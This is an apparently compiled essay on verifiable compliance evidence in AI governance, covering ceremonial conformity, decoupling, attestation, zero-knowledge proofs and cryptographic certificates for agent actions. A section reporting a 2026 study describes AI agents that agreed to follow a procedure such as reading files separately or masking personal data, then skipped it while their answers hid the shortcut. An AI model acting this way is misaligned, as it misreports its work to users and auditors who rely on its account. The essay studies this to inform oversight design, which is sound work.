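# Verifiable compliance evidence and ceremonial conformity in AI governance

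## Ceremonial compliance and the new forms of proof

Verifiable compliance evidence is any record or proof of rule-following that an outsider can check without trusting the company that supplies it. Such evidence is fairly new in AI governance, the laws, standards and company policies that aim to keep AI systems safe. Cryptography and specialised computer chips now let a company produce proof, very hard to fake, that a particular program ran or a particular check took place. Sociologists have long worried that organisations often follow a rule for the legitimacy it brings, with little effect on the rule's purpose. They call this ceremonial conformity. Better proof could end the habit in AI, but it could also tempt companies and regulators to settle on rules that make compliance easy to prove and do little for safety.

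Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A regulator requires every answer to pass a filter that blocks any phrase on a list of dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a poison. The company attaches to each answer a cryptographic proof that the filter ran on it, and the regulator checks every proof. The chatbot then tells a parent to give a child ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller. The answer contains no phrase on the list, so it passes the filter with a valid proof. The company has been honest and followed the rule, but the answer is still dangerous. This failure results from the specification gap, the difference between a rule written precisely enough to prove ("the filter ran") and its purpose ("the answers do not hurt people").

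### Why organisations adopt rules and then work around them

Much of the later work on this problem builds on the theory that Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure, its blueprint of offices, programmes and goals, from the daily work of its staff, and cited a generation of research that had found a wide gap between the two. Earlier theorists had assumed that organisations have departments, policies and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently. If the formal structure does not direct the work, there must be another reason why organisations keep adding to it.

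Their explanation is legitimacy. Modern societies hold firm ideas about what a proper organisation looks like, and laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' definitions of negligence all enforce them. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people accept them as proper without asking what they do for the work, not because they are false. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not it becomes more efficient. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. An economic forecast that no one reads can still reassure investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can point to the forecast as a sign that they acted prudently. After the overdose, the chatbot company could point to its proofs for the same purpose.

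Structures that please outsiders often interfere with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly (a mandated curriculum may not suit the pupils), and rules from different authorities contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan consider several responses and find drawbacks in each. An organisation that refuses the rules loses support, one that openly admits the mismatch discredits itself, and one that promises reform concedes that its present structure is inadequate. The stable solution is to keep the structure but let the work depart from it, with staff sorting out problems informally. This is decoupling, a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does or achieves.

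The gap lasts only while few people look into it, because close inspection would put the inconsistencies on public record. Meyer and Rowan therefore propose that such organisations try to minimise inspection, both by their own managers and by outsiders. They hand work to professionals whom managers do not supervise. They keep their goals vague and count categories instead of results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments help to sustain the arrangement by taking credentials at face value, because relationships based on categories are steadier than those based on inspection. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence.

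Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions but left others to test them. They did not regard decoupling as fraud, since staff who believe in the organisation may work hard behind the scenes to get good results. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but it is much harder to show that a school's graduates were poorly taught. In AI safety, a tester can check a single answer, but judging whether a system is safe across millions of conversations is more like judging the school.

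Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that policymakers often promote a practice without expecting organisations to take it very seriously. This contradicts the usual assumption in decoupling theory that the people who write the rules mean them. If the paper is right, a regulator can willingly take part in ceremonial compliance, and stronger evidence from companies would not by itself change what the regulator wants.

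### Auditing as a ritual

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) doubted that audits were a simple remedy for a gap that persists because nobody checks. Political demands for accountability had spread auditing far beyond company accounts, including into British public services. Power argued that people expected more assurance from audits than audits could deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with unintended effects.

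An auditor can seldom judge the work of a hospital ward or a university department directly, so the organisation builds control systems and reporting lines that an auditor can inspect. Power's later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), treats the changes organisations make in order to be "made auditable" as the main driver of the growth of the audit society. The result can be an audit ritual, which reassures outsiders but mainly examines what is easy to check. One sign of it is a new unit set up to deal with the auditors, so that the audit does take place but is kept apart from the rest of the organisation.

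Auditing has kept growing despite its many critics. According to Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, critics also faulted the original book for not explaining the mechanism behind this persistence. The 2019 article supplies one, in which staff who produce the same records year after year come to treat them as the facts of performance, even when they know the records distort the work, and carry the habit into new areas. But Power does not regard the process as purely harmful, because a value that nobody records is easy to ignore. He gives the example of hospitals, where the cost of patient care was an economists' idea until accountants put figures on it and managers had to reckon with it. On this view, auditing makes a value visible but reduces it to what can be recorded.

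In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) apply Power's idea to AI. They define auditability as the capacity of an AI system and the processes around it to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain how the system reaches its outputs. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs, though its duties for those systems do not yet apply. Verma and colleagues describe a field that is not ready for this: developers often treat documentation as an optional chore, auditors lack standard tools and metrics, and outsiders do not find companies' internal audits credible. Evidence that outsiders can check without trusting the company addresses the credibility problem very well. It is also cheap and quick to check once the tools exist, which makes it convenient to use in an audit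 ritual.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Unlike the building with the unenforced No Smoking sign, the chatbot company did exactly what the rule required. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call the building's situation policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a rule on paper but does not carry it out. The company's situation is means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out the rule but the rule does not produce the result its makers wanted.

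A charity that adopts a strategic plan to win a grant but doesn't carry it out is an example of policy–practice decoupling. Funders often make such a plan a condition of a grant. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of a random sample of 200 nonprofit organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some of the leaders had come to believe fervently in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice.

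*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) gives two examples of means–ends decoupling. In one, the partners in a research consortium put substantial resources into a joint project but missed its goal. In the other, the British police adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts. The second example could also be classed as policy–practice decoupling, since one could equally say that the police barely carried out the policy. The word "ends" is ambiguous too. Bromley and colleagues cite recycling schemes and employee diversity programmes because these may contribute little to an organisation's core goals, but a recycling scheme that is marginal to a bank's business can still recycle a lot of paper. For a safety rule, the relevant end is the protection it is meant to provide.

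Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential than policy–practice decoupling. Pressure for accountability and transparency pushes organisations to do what their policies say. But when the link between means and ends is unclear, monitoring and evaluation make internal structures more complex, prolong reform indefinitely, and often divert resources from core goals. Frank Wijen's *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014) develops this into a theory of a trade-off between compliance and achievement.

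Jabbouri and colleagues' review of research on both kinds of decoupling describes the same shift. As monitoring grows, organisations put into practice what they had adopted for show, but may still miss the goal. That sequence is plausible, but it does not establish that monitoring causes the failure. The consortium's missed goal, for instance, is not evidence either way about the effect of monitoring. If nobody followed a rule, people may not have noticed that it didn't work, in which case stricter enforcement exposes the weakness without creating it. Showing that proof makes means–ends decoupling worse would require further evidence, such as effort moving away from safety or rule-makers choosing weaker rules because they are easier to check.

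### Signed logs, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A signed log is a running record in which a computer attaches a digital signature to each entry. The computer calculates the signature from the entry's text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. Changing one character makes the check fail. To expose deletions, many logs also chain their entries together with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of entry number *i* is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), where eᵢ is the entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, so removing one entry changes every fingerprint after it. A company that holds the key could still rebuild the whole chain, so an outsider needs to receive a copy of the latest fingerprint from time to time. Even then, the log shows only what the company recorded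 and that the record has not changed since. The checks cannot detect entries that were false when signed or events that the company never logged.

Hardware attestation ties the evidence to the program itself. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's control software. When the program loads, the hardware takes a fingerprint of its code and signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a description of the platform. An outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six such platforms, from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia, and cites a 2025 industry survey in which 18 percent of organisations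 used the technology in production and 57 percent were testing it. The paper stresses that protection stops at the boundary of the TEE. An AI agent, a system that plans and uses tools with little human help, may run inside while the databases and online services it uses are outside. The fingerprint also only identifies the program that ran, so someone still has to know what that program does.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement about private data is true, which reveals nothing else about the data. For example, the holder of a digital identity card could prove that she is over 18 without disclosing her date of birth. Such a proof system must meet three conditions: an honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one (soundness), and the checker learns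 nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). An AI company can publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, a value that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them, and later prove that the same model produced a given output from a given input. The checker does not have to trust the company's computers, although systems differ in their assumptions and in how much computing they need. The company can prove only precise mathematical statements, such as "the filter returned *pass* on this text." It could not prove that "this advice is safe for a child" unless someone first defined safety as a calculation.

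### The puzzle

Policy–practice decoupling depends on a lack of inspection, and these techniques make inspection easy. If a regulator requires a valid proof with every answer, a company that skips the filter has no proof to submit, and the regulator's software can flag the missing proof without a site visit. The company then cannot avoid inspection of whatever the proof covers. But someone still has to run the check and act on failures, and, as Meyer and Rowan observed of accrediting agencies, outsiders sometimes prefer not to.

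Proof that the filter ran does not address means–ends decoupling, because it does not change how well the filter prevents overdoses. It may make the problem worse if engineers spend their time producing proofs, or if the regulator replaces a vague but important rule with one that a machine can verify. No study appears to have measured such a drift in AI directly, so much of the evidence has to come from older fields that have tried tamper-resistant records, such as trucking and pollution control.

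Proof of compliance may end ceremonial conformity, because companies can no longer pretend to follow a rule. It may instead change the form ceremonial conformity takes, so that companies faithfully follow poor rules rather than pretend to follow good ones. Or the outcome may depend on who writes the rule, who checks the evidence, and who has to change the rule when it fails.

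## Whether stricter compliance costs results: the theory

A rule can fail even when everyone follows it. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, the management scholar Frank Wijen went further, arguing that in some fields the measures that get organisations to follow a rule also make the rule less likely to achieve its goal. If he is right, a regulator that insists on perfect proof of compliance may get less safety than one that demands less proof. An economic theory of incentives leads to a similar warning through different reasoning. Other researchers disagree, because they have found organisations that adopted a rule for show and seem to have come to follow it in earnest.

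### Wijen's trade-off

Wijen wrote about voluntary sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels such as Fairtrade and the Marine Stewardship Council. A company accepts social or environmental rules and in return may use a label that customers trust. Research on what these standards achieve is inconclusive. Some studies report a benefit, while others report a small effect, no effect, or a negative one.

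His explanation starts from opacity, the difficulty of seeing what organisations do, what causes the outcome, or how large the outcome is. One source is causal complexity. Poverty, for example, has economic, political and historical causes that feed back on one another, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Practices also vary widely between regions, and a newcomer who copies a neighbour may copy the wrong practice. Finally, much of the relevant conduct is invisible. A shopper cannot tell from a piece of fruit how the grower treated the workers.

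Under these conditions many companies will adopt a standard in name only. Some want the label's price premium without the expense of earning the label, and know that nobody checks. Others have not noticed a problem or do not know how to fix it. The same mix of causes appears in AI companies. According to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, the gap between ethical principles and daily practice can come from individual staff who face high uncertainty, misaligned incentives or poorly defined jobs, as well as from decisions at the top.

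Standard-setters have three ways to respond. They can replace vague aims such as "promoting social equity" with concrete rules that apply to everyone, such as bans on child labour and forced labour. They can strengthen the incentives by making the label worth more and withdrawing it from companies that cheat. The Fair Labor Association, for instance, sends outside auditors on unannounced visits to large clothing and footwear producers. Finally, standard-setters can teach "best practices", as the coffee standard UTZ Certified does by giving farmers technical advice. Uniform practices also make inspection easier, because the inspector looks for the same thing everywhere. Wijen expects few companies in an opaque field to really comply without these measures.

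But the same measures make the goal harder to reach. A concrete rule addresses one part of a complex problem, and enforcing it can shift the problem elsewhere. Small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing its ban on child labour could reduce a family's income and therefore the children's chances of going to school. The critics also reported that making small farmers join cooperatives had worsened their exploitation by established cocoa bosses. A uniform rule may suit one place but not another. For example, a fixed fishing quota can fail because the fish migrate. Strict compliance also suppresses judgement. A farmer who knows a better way to reach the goal may not use it, because the inspector checks for the prescribed method.

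Wijen concludes that rule-makers in opaque fields face a trade-off. Rigid rules secure compliance but miss the goal, while flexible rules could reach the goal but let cheats pretend to comply. He thinks careful design can soften the trade-off but not remove it. He does not extend the claim to fields where causes and results are clear, such as athletics, where strict drug tests need not undermine fair competition.

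Hardware attestation would add a technical form of this rigidity to the medicines chatbot. Changing a program changes its fingerprint, so an engineer who finds a better way to catch overdoses must get the new version approved before its attestations count as evidence of compliance. Until then, the company can prove compliance only by running the older, less effective filter.

The Fairtrade examples are limited evidence of a trade-off between strict compliance and results, because they show the harm that a badly chosen rule can do. A better rule would reduce that harm as surely as looser enforcement would. Wijen suggests that in very poor regions a standard could limit children's working hours and tasks and require employers to provide schooling, most of which an inspector could check. The trade-off is unavoidable only where no rule is both easy to check and good for its purpose. Wijen's article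 is conceptual and does not establish how common such cases are.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes another way compliance could reduce control, this one specific to AI. As a company adds legal, ethics, cybersecurity, audit and procurement reviews, authority over the AI system spreads across so many departments that supervision becomes incoherent. But the hypothesis is about the number of overseers, and a company could prove compliance with a strict rule without adding many.

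### The dispute over decoupling

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected that Wijen used "decoupling" for two different problems. An organisation that adopts a rule for show depends on the good faith of outsiders and gets into trouble when they start to check, whereas one whose methods do not work has a technical problem and needs better design. Haack and Schoeneborn also argued that the two ideas rest on incompatible assumptions. In the sociological tradition behind Meyer and Rowan's work, people construct their goals and keep revising them, often in light of the means available, so there is no fixed end from which the means could be decoupled.

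They also thought Wijen's account was static. A company that adopts a standard for show has to explain itself to its critics, and in doing so it may revise its goals and start to do what it promised. Policy–practice decoupling might therefore be a step towards rules that work.

Wijen replied in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra* (2015) that his critics had not contested the trade-off itself. He was not much troubled by the charge of theoretical impurity and thought scholars of institutions should care whether rules work. He conceded more about change over time, agreeing that adoption for show can become substantive and that rule-makers and companies may come to interpret a rule more similarly. But he thought full agreement unlikely, because an opaque field allows so many interpretations of the same rule and because interests differ. A company that joined a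 scheme to gain access to a market will still be tempted to avoid expensive pollution controls, however often it meets the people who run the scheme.

The argument about vocabulary matters little to a parent whose child has received an overdose. But if goals adapt to the available means, proof could do damage even when everyone is honest. Once a company can prove that a filter ran, regulators may gradually redefine a safe chatbot as one whose filter provably ran. The rule would then meet its goal by definition, even if there were no fewer overdoses than before.

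### Two types of opacity

Wijen and Flowers (2023), in *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, narrow Wijen's earlier theory by distinguishing two types of opacity. Behavioural opacity comes from people's difficulty in interpreting an issue and acting on it, while systemic opacity comes from the complexity, diversity and constant change of the setting. They argue that rigid standards work well for transparent issues and under behavioural opacity, where people mainly need clear instructions, but are counterproductive under systemic opacity. For issues with both types, they recommend moderate rigidity.

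The chatbot company could face either type. If its engineers are unsure which version of the filter to run, a precise rule backed by proof will help. But whether an answer leads to an overdose depends on the child's weight, what the parent has already given, and how the parent reads the answer. A rule that fixes the list of forbidden phrases accounts for almost none of these factors. Cryptographic proof can show what a company did, but it doesn't help anyone work out what causes harm.

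Wijen and Flowers illustrate their theory with two leading standards, one for fisheries and one for real estate. Both dealt effectively with transparent issues but had limited success with opaque ones. These results partly fit the theory, but limited success does not establish that rigid standards make things worse.

### A model of provable and unprovable effort

An economic theory explains how rewarding compliance could backfire even without opacity in Wijen's broad sense. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they could measure and reward performance, because most jobs involve several tasks and a reward for one draws attention away from the rest. Critics of paying teachers by test results, for example, feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the test.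 Similarly, home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that such a bonus would lead contractors to sacrifice courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. Commercial building contracts do include such incentives, because clients can specify and monitor quality.

A simplified version of their model applies the idea to proof. Suppose the chatbot company chooses an amount *a* of provable effort, such as running the filter and generating proofs, and an amount *b* of unprovable effort, such as having pharmacists study difficult conversations. Its costs are

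(a² + b²)/2 + kab.

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number *k*, between −1 and 1, describes how each kind of effort affects the cost of the other. If *k* is positive, more of one raises the cost of the other, perhaps because the same engineers do both. If *k* is negative, more of one lowers the cost of the other.

The company earns βa + γb. The regulator controls β, the reward for provable effort, which might be market access or protection from fines. The reward for unprovable effort, γ, comes from elsewhere, such as professional pride or the company's reputation. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people do some work without explicit incentives, and note that this assumption matters a great deal when there is more than one task.

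The company gains most when the last unit of each kind of effort costs exactly what it earns:

a + kb = β

b + ka = γ

The second equation gives b = γ − ka. Putting this into the first gives a(1 − k²) = β − kγ, and so

a = (β − kγ)/(1 − k²)

b = (γ − kβ)/(1 − k²)

When *k* is positive, a larger β raises *a* and lowers *b*. Effort moves towards what the regulator rewards and away from what it cannot check, which is one form of displacement. Misconduct can also move from what the regulator monitors to what it does not. For example, a truck driver whose electronic log enforces a limit on hours may speed to make up the time.

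Whether displacement reduces safety depends on how much each kind of effort contributes. Suppose safety equals a + 3b, so a unit of unprovable effort adds three times as much safety as a unit of provable effort, and let k = 0.5 and γ = 1. Effort cannot fall below zero, a limit that affects only the last row of the table.

| Reward for provable effort (β) | Provable effort (a) | Unprovable effort (b) | Safety (a + 3b) |
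|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.6 | 1.47 | 0.27 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the regulator raises the reward from 1 to 1.6, provable effort more than doubles but safety falls from 2.67 to 2.27. A regulator who looked only at the proofs would see a large improvement. Beyond a reward of 2, the company has no unprovable effort left to cut, so safety starts to rise again. At a reward of 3, safety returns to the level in the first row, but the company's costs are nine times as high.

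That recovery depends on provable effort making up for the loss of effort that can't be proved. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the home builder assumes that it cannot. In the model, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without some attention to the qualities that nobody can measure, however punctual the builder is. The best contract in that case pays a fixed sum and offers no bonus.

The harm is far from inevitable, however. Substituting the formulas for *a* and *b* into a + 3b shows that each extra unit of β changes safety by

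(1 − 3k)/(1 − k²).

This is zero when *k* = 1/3, positive when *k* is smaller and negative when *k* is larger. With *k* = 0.2, the same increase in the reward still reduces unprovable effort, from 0.83 to 0.71, but safety rises from 3.33 to 3.58 because the gain in provable effort outweighs the loss. Evidence of displacement is therefore not enough to show that a rule has backfired. If *k* is negative, the two kinds of effort reinforce each other and both increase. With *k* = −0.5, safety rises from 8 to 10. This could happen if the records the company keeps for its proofs also helped the pharmacists to find dangerous answers.

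Better measurement does not move the turning point. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the reward that maximises the combined gain of employer and worker. With the numbers used here, its numerator is 1 − 3k, and measurement error appears only in the denominator. A more accurate measure therefore justifies a stronger reward if the task is already worth rewarding, but it cannot make the task worth rewarding. They note that the best reward for a desirable activity can be zero even when the measure is perfectly reliable. This result applies directly to a cryptographic proof, which is a nearly perfect measure of whether a filter ran.

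The model also suggests a possible benefit of the separate compliance units that Power regarded as a sign of an audit ritual. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewards for the measured work do not draw effort away from the unmeasured work. A team that only produces proofs might therefore protect the pharmacists' time, as long as the company still pays for the pharmacists.

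Weak rules can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts the system to a particular use. In this model, a low safety minimum that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. The cause is that the rule is too weak and binds only one of the two companies. A gap between provable and unprovable effort plays no part, because the model treats safety as a single quantity that the regulator can enforce with strict penalties. A regulator that relaxed its demands on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own products or decisions, could therefore avoid displacement and still make products less safe.

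### How a ritual can become real

In the model, the company's own motive for unprovable effort, γ, stays the same whatever the regulator does. Research on recoupling, the process by which a rule first adopted for show comes to govern practice, gives reasons to doubt this assumption. If following a rule makes a company care more about the rule's purpose, γ will rise. In the example with k = 0.5, a small rise in γ, from 1 to 1.12, would cancel the entire loss of safety caused by raising β from 1 to 1.6.

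*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) studied this process among banks that finance dams, mines and power plants. After campaigns by environmental groups, ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of such projects. By May 2012 it had 77 adopters. The researchers interviewed 34 people, including bankers and campaigners, and analysed more than 750 documents published between 2003 and 2010.

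Much of the early adoption looked ceremonial. One campaigner said that a bank could join just by issuing a press release. Interviewees described banks that relabelled a project loan as "corporate finance" so that the principles would not apply. At first the banks talked mainly about how widely the standard had spread and why it was good for business, while campaigners complained that it changed little. From about 2007 the banks talked more about carrying out the principles. They took up their critics' demands for transparency and enforcement, and promised training, new procedures and public reports.

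Haack and colleagues attribute the change to what they call moral entrapment. A bank that has publicly endorsed a value gives its critics a standard to hold it to, and its managers may change their conduct to avoid embarrassment. Such promises gradually lead to a commitment that few managers intended at the start. The banks also had to appoint specialists to handle the principles, and some of them became internal advocates for the principles. Interviewees compared the principles to a Trojan horse. Some banks that had not signed said they stayed out because the principles "may get out of control", which suggests that bankers did not regard signing as an empty gesture.

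Haack and colleagues suggest that tougher entry requirements could have limited the standard to a small group of banks and prevented the gradual change of attitude. They therefore recommend tolerating some decoupling while companies learn, which is nearly the opposite of demanding proof from the first day.

The study's weakness is that it measured talk and, as the paper acknowledges, contains no direct evidence that any individual bank changed its lending. A bank that has learned its critics' vocabulary may only have become better at ceremonial conformity. One campaigner described banks that resisted a demand for years and then offered a much weaker version, such as a working group. Haack and colleagues cite other evidence of recoupling inside organisations, from Hallett (2010) and from Tilcsik's *From ritual to reality* (2010), which studied a post-communist government agency. The nonprofit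 leaders in Bromley and colleagues' study who became believers in strategic planning may be another example.

It is also unclear whether a narrow technical proof could set off the same process. The Equator Principles committed banks to broad aims, and campaigners could keep pointing to the gap between those aims and the banks' loans. A company that promised only to run a filter, and can prove it did, has kept its promise in full. Moral entrapment would need a wider public commitment, such as a promise that the chatbot's advice will not harm children. Staffing may matter too, because a pharmacist hired to maintain the filter might start to argue for safer answers, whereas an engineer hired to maintain the proof software would have less reason to.

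### The institutional game

Recoupling helps only if the rule is worth following. Ramoglou and colleagues describe a case in which a ritual became real practice and did harm. The development charity TDO (a pseudonym) worked on energy, water, food and poverty in Asia. To reassure donors, its British head office began to count the people who benefited from its projects. The Asia office took the count as its target. It gave up much of its experimental work on local problems and instead copied existing projects that added a few thousand beneficiaries. It also avoided advocacy, whose effects are hard to count. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. The director for Asia called it a success story "in the books" but a failure "for us".

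The British director who had introduced the count told the researchers that he wanted it only to give supporters a sense of the charity's scale, and he was frustrated that some staff treated it as what mattered most. Ramoglou and colleagues call this the institutional game, in which a policymaker promotes a practice but silently expects organisations to adopt it for show. Policymakers seldom say so openly because it would risk their professional standing. The game works when everyone shares enough background to understand what the policymaker wants. It failed at TDO because the Asia office lacked that background, although several of its managers could hardly believe that head office wanted them to take such a poor measure seriously.

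This reverses the usual worry about decoupling. If carrying out a bad rule in full diverts an organisation from its goal, the freedom to ignore the rule protects the goal. But the evidence for the institutional game is thin. It comes mainly from one charity, whose "policymaker" was its own director rather than a government official. After the policy had failed, he also had an obvious reason to say he had never meant it to guide the work. The paper treats what policymakers really think as an empirical question. It also limits its argument to auditing and measurement, and excludes rules that express ethical commitments such as human rights. A requirement to prove that a safety filter ran belongs partly to both groups.

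Where the shared background is missing, Ramoglou and colleagues advise policymakers to tell organisations openly to adopt the practice for legitimacy, and to warn them not to let it direct their work. That advice would be hard to follow under automatic verification. A human inspector can let a poor rule lapse by not asking about it. But if the regulator's software rejects every answer that lacks a valid proof, the company has to carry out the rule in full, whatever the regulator privately thinks of it.

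## Cryptographic proof that an AI agent followed a policy

Without automatic verification, people often have to trust a promise. There is evidence that this trust can be badly misplaced when an AI agent promises to do a job in a particular way.

### Agents that promise a procedure and skip it

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) measures how often AI models agree to follow an instruction about how to do a task and then don't follow it. For example, an assistant that an auditor asks to open fifty files one at a time may agree, then run a single command that summarises all fifty. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which a model agreed to follow the instruction minus the share in which it did, as determined from the log of its tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software). The study ran thirteen experiments with 2,031 sessions, mostly on six models, including Claude Sonnet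 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

With the default wording, no model read the files one by one in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times but never followed it. Firmer wording had inconsistent effects. An explicit ban on batch reading raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance to 100 percent but left GPT-4o's at zero.

Compliance also varied greatly with the kind of instruction:

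| Instruction | Average compliance, six models |
|---|---|
| Read each file separately | 0% |
| Mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes this pattern to training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the raters see a detailed explanation but not whether the model masked a name. The paper cites Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that effort goes to the tasks somebody measures and rewards. The experiments did not vary the reward given in training, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Whatever the cause, an auditor who judged these models by their written reasons would have found almost complete records and learned nothing about whether the models masked names.

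Reading the models' answers was not much help either. Nine volunteers classified sessions from the text alone, and the majority never recognised the fifteen cases where the model had followed the procedure. AI models given the same task were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among the three categories. Shin supports this with a result from information theory that no analysis of a text can extract more information about the agent's actions than the text contains. This limits detection but does not rule it out, since the AI judges did beat chance. Automatic scoring of the tool-call logs was at least 95 percent accurate.

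The figures probably do not describe current agents, because newer systems have replaced all six models. Shin summarizes the default wording as "check these files", so it is unclear how firmly the agents in those sessions were asked to read the files separately. The gap was also easy to narrow. One correction from the user fixed all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it, and removing the batch-reading tool raised compliance from zero to 75 percent. But users could not have told from the answer that the agent had taken a shortcut they needed to correct.

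The study's remedy is an ordinary log without cryptography, which is enough when the customer runs the agent and keeps the log. When the vendor keeps the log, the customer has to trust the vendor not to edit it, and a careful vendor has no way to distinguish itself from a careless one. Proof that an outsider can check would solve both problems.

### Turning a policy into an equation

A log shows an agent's action only after it has happened. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that agents attach a proof to an action before it takes effect. A bank's software, for example, would refuse any payment order without a valid certificate, whoever sent it.

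First, someone writes the policy as a logical predicate, a statement that is either true or false of any proposed action. A program called a compiler then translates the predicate into polynomial constraints, which are equations built from additions and multiplications. Next, the agent produces a succinct proof that it has numbers satisfying these equations. A succinct proof is short and quick to check even if the calculation behind it is long. Finally, the recipient checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails.

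The translation in the second step gives every statement a score. A true statement scores zero and a false one scores more than zero:

- "*x* equals *y*" scores (x − y)².
- "*P* and *Q*" scores the sum of the two scores, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "*P* or *Q*" scores their product, which is zero if either is zero.
- A range check, such as "*x* is less than 10,000", scores 0 if it holds and 1 if it does not.

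The square in the first line keeps scores from being negative. Without it, a miss of 5 on one condition and a miss of −5 on another would add up to zero, the same total as if both conditions had been met.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay an invoice only if the amount is under 10,000 and the vendor is on an approved list. The approved vendors have the numbers 3, 7 and 12. Being on the list means being vendor 3 or vendor 7 or vendor 12, so for vendor number *v* the second condition scores

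(v − 3)² × (v − 7)² × (v − 12)².

For vendor 7, the product is 16 × 0 × 25 = 0. For vendor 8, who is not on the list, it is 25 × 1 × 16 = 400. Adding the score for the amount gives the total.

| Invoice | Amount score | Vendor score | Total | Can the agent prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 to vendor 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 12,000 to vendor 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 9,000 to vendor 8 | 0 | 400 | 400 | No |
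| 12,000 to vendor 8 | 1 | 400 | 401 | No |

Anyone who could see the invoice and the list could check this arithmetic without a proof. Cryptography is useful when the company wants to keep the list private or when the calculation is too long for the recipient to repeat. Gabbay's certificate therefore specifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved settings of the proof system, and includes a proof that some private data exists that makes the total zero.

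The certificate also requires evidence in a set form. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table correctly states that 2² = 4 but fails the check because it omits the earlier step from which the result follows. The check could likewise block an agent's acceptable action because the supporting record is incomplete. The proposal has no performance figures yet, and Gabbay lists measuring the proofs' overhead as future work.

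### The specification gap

Suppose the company buys a machine for 27,000 from vendor 7, which sends three invoices of 9,000 each. Every invoice scores zero, so the agent pays all three, each with a valid certificate. If the limit was meant to make a manager review large purchases, it has failed, although nobody has broken the rule or tampered with a proof. The vendor might not have intended to avoid the limit, since suppliers often bill in instalments.

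The company could tighten the rule by requiring that payments to any one vendor stay under 10,000 in a 30-day period. This would catch the three invoices if they arrived together. It would miss a purchase split between vendors 3 and 7, or one with invoices 31 days apart, and it would hold up a caterer whose small daily bills added up to the limit. The proof would also need a complete list of the month's payments, because correctly adding up an incomplete list would still give the wrong total. Each revision serves the rule's purpose better in some cases and worse in others, whereas a human clerk who saw three identical invoices might ask what they were for.

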